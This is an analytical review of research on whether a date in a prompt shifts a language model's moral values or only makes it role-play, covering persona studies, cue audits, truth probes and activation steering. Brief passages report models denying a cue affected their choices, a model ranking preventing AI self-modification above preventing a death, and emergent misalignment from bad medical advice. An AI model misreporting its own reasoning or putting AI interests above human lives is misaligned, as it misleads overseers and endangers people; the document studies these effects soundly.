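*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model can't produce moral verdicts and remain purely descriptive. The paper responds to Delphi, a system trained on online workers' judgments of briefly described actions. Delphi's developers called it a model of descriptive ethics. But when Delphi answers "it's bad", that is a claim about how people ought to behave, even if it is only a prediction of what the workers would have said.

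The argument applies most clearly to the second prompt, where a reader may see only a verdict. It is weaker for the first, because "60% of Americans will say it is wrong" makes clear whose opinion it is, though a user could still treat that number as moral advice.

Talat and colleagues also object to treating the average judgment of the present as correct. They quote John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* that a belief nearly impossible to escape in one age can become "so palpable an absurdity" to a later one that people struggle to imagine how anyone believed it. Their own examples are the justification of slavery in the nineteenth century and homophobia in the twentieth. They see no reason to expect future generations to judge us differently from how we judge the past.

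If they are right, a model that gives present norms for 2100 may be both predicting poorly and repeating a moral mistake. Qiu and colleagues worry most about the moral mistake, because assistants that learn today's preferences could help entrench today's moral errors. But we can't tell from Mill's observation which current beliefs are mistaken. Asking a model to imagine how people in 2100 will judge them doesn't solve this, since the model has no access to the arguments or experiences that will change people's minds.

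Even a perfect forecast would not settle what is right, because later opinion can be worse. If later opinion were always wiser, the nine-point fall in the Gallup figures between 2022 and 2026 would count as moral progress. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about the direction of moral progress, but they give the most credit in PG-Predict for resembling later centuries and call the result a measure of progress. Ghenis is more careful and proposes forecasts as information for democratic debate, with no moral authority of their own.

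## Telling role-play from a change in disposition

Suppose a system prompt says "Today is 1 June 1955" and the model tells a user that mothers of young children should not take paid jobs. Someone might conclude that the date changed the model's values, which could mean three different things:

- The model's weights changed.
- The weights stayed the same, but the date activated a different tendency to judge and act, which also affects tasks that don't ask about mothers or about 1955.
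- The model reported someone else's view, such as the usual opinion in 1955, and behaves as before in everything else.

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a 1955 date in one conversation doesn't affect a new conversation without it. Some chat programs save notes from earlier conversations, but they do this by adding the notes to later prompts. Changing the weights takes training, such as the fine-tuning on novels from the 1950s.

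*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) writes the value a model expresses as *v* = *C*(*P*, *E*), where *P* is what training has stored in the weights, *E* is the prompt, and *C* is the reasoning that turns the two into an answer. Adding a date to the prompt changes *E* and may change *C*, but not *P*. The formula doesn't distinguish a tendency that the date activates from a view that the model reports, because in both cases a different *E* produces a different *v*. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure more than the model's answer to the dated prompt.

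### The model as an actor

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot is always playing a part. The prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as somebody who fits the description would. In one of their examples, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup might name France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. In their view, the model is playing a helpful and knowledgeable person "from the standpoint of 2018" and doesn't literally believe the answer.

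A 1955 prompt would then give the model a different character to play, and the remark about mothers would belong to that character. The prompt need not fix a single character, however. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an actor in improvised theatre and illustrate the point with the game of twenty questions. When the model says it has thought of an object, no object is fixed, so regenerating its final answer may produce a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A model given a 1955 date might likewise answer as a disapproving clergyman in one run and as a working widow in the next, so researchers need repeated runs to find out whether there is a stable tendency.

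On this account, the underlying model has no "true authentic voice", so looking for its real opinion beneath the role would be a mistake. The modern answer also comes from a role, that of the helpful assistant.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before assistant training, and they say it is unclear how well their role-play account applies afterwards. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *On the functional self of LLMs* asks whether models also acquire a deeply internalized character with persistent values. The philosopher David Chalmers, cited by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, similarly distinguishes merely playing a role from realizing it. If assistant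 training produces a character of that kind, a date in the prompt could either change the model's own judgments or only lead it to role-play different ones.

A role can still govern what a model does. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that if a chatbot with access to email and a bank account cheats someone, it is little consolation to the victim that the chatbot was only playing a role. The same is true for a woman whose job application a model rejects because of a date in its prompt. Calling the behavior role-play may explain where the decision came from, but she and the employer still wouldn't know which other decisions the role affects, how long it lasts or how to end it.

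### How far other prompts move values

Four studies show how much a prompt can change the values a model expresses. None of them varies the year, so they only suggest what effect a year might have.

Some of the values a model expresses hardly change when it role-plays different people. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) gave seven models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, two questionnaires about morals and values. Each model answered as 200 invented people with random combinations of age, sex, religion, education, occupation and country. Each statement had six possible answers, from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option. Repeating the test with two more sets of 200 invented people gave almost the same results, with correlations of around 0.99.

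To measure how strongly answers cluster, Lee and colleagues use an inertia index, 1 − *H* / log₂ 6, where *H* is the entropy of the answers. The index is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 0 if the answers spread evenly over all six options. An even split between two options gives 1 − 1 / 2.585 = 0.61. The table also shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between answers with and without a persona, which is higher when personas change the answers more.

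| Moral area | Inertia index | Divergence | Share of answers on the two commonest neighbouring options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Avoiding harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty to one's group | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

High inertia is not always an error, since most real people would presumably agree with one of the statements, that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Still, if a year in the prompt works like these personas, 1955 should shift answers about obedience or sexual purity more easily than answers about cruelty.

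In a test with three models, the persona's religion had a large effect on some answers. The average score for valuing tradition was 2.48 for personas with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox Christian personas. The effect of religion was 1.42 standard deviations for tradition but 0.32 for universalism, which covers concern for everyone's welfare. Lee and colleagues warn that some of the effect may reflect stereotypes. Stereotyping is also a risk when a prompt names a decade.

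Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changed only the task, whereas Lee and colleagues told the models who to be. They collected over 1.2 million choices between two options from five models. In one experiment, the models chose between countries on questions such as which had "better vibes" or was more democratic. They made the choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, or without any task.

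The researchers compared every pair of contexts for each model and trait, and found a significant difference in 37% of the 300 comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% when they reworded the prompt and 5% when they changed the randomness setting.

A second experiment compared 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or stopping an AI's shutdown. The overall order was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

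Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five estimates of this exchange rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, though noise alone would put that ratio above 1. The average ratio between two contexts was 1.55. A video script also has to be in the voice of the user who will read it out, so the video-script context is closer to a period-author prompt than to a bare date.

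One sentence can shift a model's moral choice. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families to choose, for example, between saving five young people and six old ones. They posed each choice without a cue, with a cue favouring one group, and with the same cue reversed to favour the other. Most cues were single sentences, such as a claim about what people prefer in surveys, and none was a date.

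The cues shifted choices by an average of 15.0 percentage points on these dilemmas, 17.7 on a test of social stereotypes and 12.3 on a set of everyday dilemmas. Repeating a prompt without a cue shifted them by only 1.1 to 2.5 points. Irrelevant sentences of similar form did not explain the effects. However, a date could have a much smaller average effect because, unlike each of these cues, it doesn't favour one of the options.

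On the life-saving dilemmas, 17.7% of the significant effects went in the opposite direction to the cue, as did 10.5% of those on the stereotype test. A 1955 date might likewise lead a model to defend modern values more strongly than usual.

Background information can affect a choice even when it is irrelevant. In *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), La Cava and Tagarelli had eight small open models act as people facing a moral choice. In one case, Alex has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first described a good, neutral or bad deed from the person's past. Replacing a bad deed with a good one made the most moral choice more likely by 0.1 to 15.4 points, depending on the model, and the effect was statistically significant in five models.

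An actor keeping Alex's character consistent would behave this way. But the deed still shifted three models' choices when someone else had done it, even though a stranger's honesty is no evidence of Alex's character. Some of the influence must therefore come from the text itself. A 1955 date might also affect a model's judgments without the model taking on a character from 1955.

### Asking the model whose view it is

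The simplest test is to ask the model two questions under the same 1955 date: "What did most people in 1955 think about mothers of young children taking paid jobs?" and "What do you think?" If the model says that most people disapproved but that it thinks each mother should decide for herself, the date hasn't changed its stated opinion.

The opposite result, in which the model also disapproves in its second answer, is harder to interpret because "you" may have meant the character. That meaning is almost certain if the prompt told the model to play someone, and possible if it only gave a date.

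A researcher can then ask the model to "leave the date aside and answer as yourself." If the model returns to the modern view, that shows the 1955 answer had not replaced it. But the 1955 view may still have influenced the model before the request, because a tendency that depends on context should also disappear when the context changes. And if Marks and colleagues are right, "yourself" selects another character, the Assistant.

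In a less abrupt test, Sturgeon and colleagues had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from various periods. The model first asserted a belief of the period that is now known to be false, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light. The next message was "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

When challenged, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on 300 in-character answers for each figure defended only 14.2% of these false beliefs. It defended 64.9% of statements that were accepted then and are still true, so it didn't simply withdraw every claim that was challenged. Models given only a prompt defended the false beliefs even less often. They often withdrew the claim but stayed in character, so a model can still be speaking as Darwin when it rejects something Darwin believed.

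The same challenge would work less well for norms. "Many experts disagree" is a strong hint about the aether, but experts in 1955 might have agreed that mothers should stay at home. A better challenge would ask the model for its reasons without suggesting which side is right.

Researchers could also ask the model whether the date affected its answer. Blandfort and colleagues asked a similar question after their cues. In 78% of cases where a cue had backfired significantly, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. Some of these denials may be true, because the cue changed how often the model made a choice, and it might have made that particular choice anyway. But a model can't observe what it would have answered without the cue, so its own account is poor evidence either way. DeepSeek answered quite differently from GPT-5.2. In 92% of its few backfires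 on the life-saving dilemmas, it said the cue had affected its choice.

### A task that never mentions the period

A change in disposition should show up in tasks that don't ask for an opinion, such as rating job applicants, where the model has to act on a norm without stating it.

In one possible design, with invented numbers, researchers write 200 applications for a job as an accounts clerk. Each has two versions, which differ only in whether the applicant is described as the mother or the father of two young children. The qualifications have to make sense in both 1955 and 2026, so they can't include spreadsheet experience, which would be impossible in 1955, or shorthand, which would hint at an earlier period. The model rates every version from 0 to 100, once with no date and once with a 1955 date in the system prompt. In separate conversations, it says whether mothers of young children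 should be free to take paid jobs.

| | No date | 1955, small effect on ratings | 1955, large effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that approve of working mothers | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Average rating of fathers | 70 | 69 | 69 |
| Average rating of mothers | 69 | 65 | 38 |
| Gap between fathers and mothers | 1 | 4 | 31 |

Stated approval falls by 60 points in both cases, but the gap in ratings grows by 3 in one and by 30 in the other. Measuring the gap cancels out any effect the date has on all applicants equally. Approval and the ratings gap are on different scales, so we can't conclude from the 60 and the 30 that half of the attitude carried over.

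If the difference between two versions of an application has a standard deviation of 15, the average gap has a standard error of 15 / √200 = 1.06. Comparing the gaps under two prompts raises the standard error to about 1.5. The 95% range is then about 0 to 6 points for the small effect and 27 to 33 for the large one. These ranges apply to a single date, and the researchers would still need several dates from each year.

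A change of 3 points suggests that most of the 60-point shift was role-play. The model may have reported a 1955 opinion but rated the applicants as usual. Alternatively, assistant training may protect fairness in hiring especially well, which would fit the inertia that Lee and colleagues found. The task may also have returned the model to its normal role. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that well-defined tasks keep models close to their usual assistant persona, while emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature draw them away from it. So a model that rates applicants fairly might still give a worried mother advice that reflects 1955 norms.

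A change of 30 points is also ambiguous, even though it is large and nobody asked for an opinion. If the model is playing a personnel manager from 1955, rating mothers lower is part of the role. The model could also have treated the rating as a prediction of who would get the job in 1955. To reduce that risk, the instructions should ask how well each person would do the work.

To test how broad the effect is, the researchers could also have the model divide an inheritance between a son and a daughter, or recommend pupils for a science course. If the 1955 norms appeared in every task, the effect would be broad enough to meet the usual definition of a disposition, at least while the date is present. That wouldn't rule out role-play, because an actor could stay in character in all of these tasks. But the effect's dependence on the date wouldn't prove role-play either, because human dispositions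 also depend on context, and a judge can be stern in court and gentle at home without acting.

The size of the effect doesn't show whether a model is role-playing or its disposition has changed either, since models sometimes exaggerate period attitudes. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the version of a model that responds more strongly to a persona can match real people less well.

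They also tested whether persona effects survive a change of wording. In all six models, the effects measured with one wording predicted the effects under another less well than a pattern estimated from the new wording did. The applicant experiment should repeat its comparison with several versions of the date line, because a result for "Today is 1 June 1955" may not hold for "The year is 1955".

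### Removing the date, or leaving it unexplained

A lasting change might survive when researchers remove the date halfway through a conversation, but this is hard to test because a chatbot normally receives the whole conversation again before each reply. If they delete the date but keep the model's earlier answers, the prompt still contains the view that mothers should stay at home. If they delete everything, they are back to an undated prompt, and any remaining difference is noise.

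Earlier answers alone can keep a model in a role. Sturgeon and colleagues gave a model up to 32 short question-and-answer pairs about a historical figure's life without naming the figure, and the model took on that identity more often as the number of pairs grew. Blandfort and colleagues found that examples of earlier choices strongly influenced models, especially when they reasoned before answering.

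A control can separate the effect of the date from the effect of the answers it produced. The researchers copy the 1955-style answers into a conversation that never contained the date, then ask for the ratings. If the gap between fathers and mothers is again 31 points, the model is probably staying consistent with the answers presented as its own. If the gap is 4 points in the copied conversation but 31 when the date is still present, the date itself affects the ratings.

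Another test compares an unexplained date with an instruction to play a role. One version has only "Today is 1 June 1955" in the system prompt, and the other adds "Rate these applicants as a personnel manager of 1955 would." If the rating gap between groups of applicants grows by 3 points with the date alone and by 30 with the instruction added, the model discriminates mainly when asked to play the manager. If the gap grows by 30 points in both versions, the date alone is enough to produce the discrimination.

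Even then, the model may treat the date as an unspoken request. Trhlik and colleagues say they can't distinguish a shift in a model's internal preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) raises the same question about a prompt that mentions the user's country but doesn't ask for a tailored answer. Some adaptation to the user could be desirable, though one might expect the country to make no difference. Across the study's four models, information about identity helped most with topics such as religiosity and gender roles. If dates work similarly, a model is likely to adapt its answers about working mothers without being told to.

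A small or absent change in ratings would need a separate check, because the model may not have treated the year in its prompt as the present. A model can name that year while its verb tenses still place it in the 2020s.

### Looking inside the model

A model playing a role can behave identically to one whose disposition has changed, so some researchers measure activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) uses this approach because prompting alone doesn't show which behaviours a model suppresses or resists.

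Sturgeon and colleagues used a *truth probe*. They recorded a model's activations for 800 true and 800 false statements and trained a simple classifier to separate them. They then applied this probe to false statements that the historical figure the model was playing would have believed. Scores are scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. If playing Darwin made the model represent the aether as real, the score for "the aether exists" should move toward 1.

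The scores barely moved when the model only had a prompt. The prompt did have a small effect that fitted the character. For all 15 characters, period beliefs kept higher scores than equally false statements on the same subjects that the character would have rejected, but the period beliefs stayed far from the scores of true statements.

The researchers also tested three kinds of fine-tuning. The first used answers written in character. The second, called Open Character Training, used answers based on a short description of the figure's voice and worldview, along with the character's descriptions of itself. The third used bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in general (*emergent misalignment*). The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

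| Fine-tuning | Rise in truth score of false claims | Stood by them when challenged | Reasoned from them in a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row involves different false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. All three methods changed the weights, but training on answers in character hardly moved the truth score, so a model can express an outlook it hasn't adopted even after its weights change. The behavioural tests and the probe also gave somewhat different results. Open Character Training made the model stand by its claims about as often as training on bad advice did, but raised the truth score less than half as much.

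These results concern facts, and norms are harder to probe. Researchers can train a truth probe on statements that are plainly true or false, but questions such as whether mothers should take paid jobs have no agreed answers to train on. They could instead train a probe on acts that almost everyone calls right or wrong, but it might not give meaningful scores for questions on which people disagree. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that even the truth probe may partly track how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

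One of their findings could still help with norms. In the model's activations, the direction that separates what the figure believed from other false statements is almost at right angles to the direction for truth, so the model seems to represent "Darwin would have believed this" separately from "this is true". Researchers could look for a similar separation between "people in 1955 approved of this" and "this is acceptable". If the 1955 date affected only the representation of what people approved of, and the ratings of mothers still fell, role-play would be the better explanation. If the date also affected the representation of what is acceptable, it would have changed something closer to the model's own judgment.

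Lu and colleagues measured how far a model is from its usual persona. They had three models play 275 roles, with 1,200 answers for each role, and averaged the activations. The roles differed most along a line from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters such as consultants and reviewers, and the default assistant was near the consultant end. Pushing the activations away from that end made the models more willing to claim to be someone else.

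The applicant experiment could use this measurement. If a model given a 1955 date rated applicants lower for being mothers while its activations stayed in their usual place, it would be harder to argue that it was playing someone else. But evaluators and examiners are among the roles closest to the assistant, so the activations of a model playing a personnel manager might also stay there, and the test would miss the role-play.

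A more specific approach would be to look for the period in the model's activations. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) cites 2025 research on "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. MIT News describes a method that researchers used to find and adjust more than 500 concepts in this way, including personalities. A "1955 direction" could be the average difference between a model's activations with and without 1955 dates in the prompt.

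Finding such a direction wouldn't prove that the model uses it. La Cava and Tagarelli could detect good deeds in the activations of all eight models, including one where the deeds changed the model's choices by only 0.9 points. In seven models, the layer where this information was easiest to detect differed from the layer where changing it most affected the choice. But when they added the direction to the activations for a prompt with a neutral history, the most moral choice became up to 17.1 points more likely, and subtracting it made that choice up to 16.4 points less likely.

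Researchers could similarly leave the date in the prompt, subtract the 1955 direction while the model rates the applicants, and compare the result with subtracting a random direction of the same size. If only subtracting the 1955 direction reduced the gap between fathers and mothers from 31 points to near 1, a representation of the period would be causing the low ratings. A model playing a role would also need that representation, so this result alone wouldn't show whether the model was role-playing.
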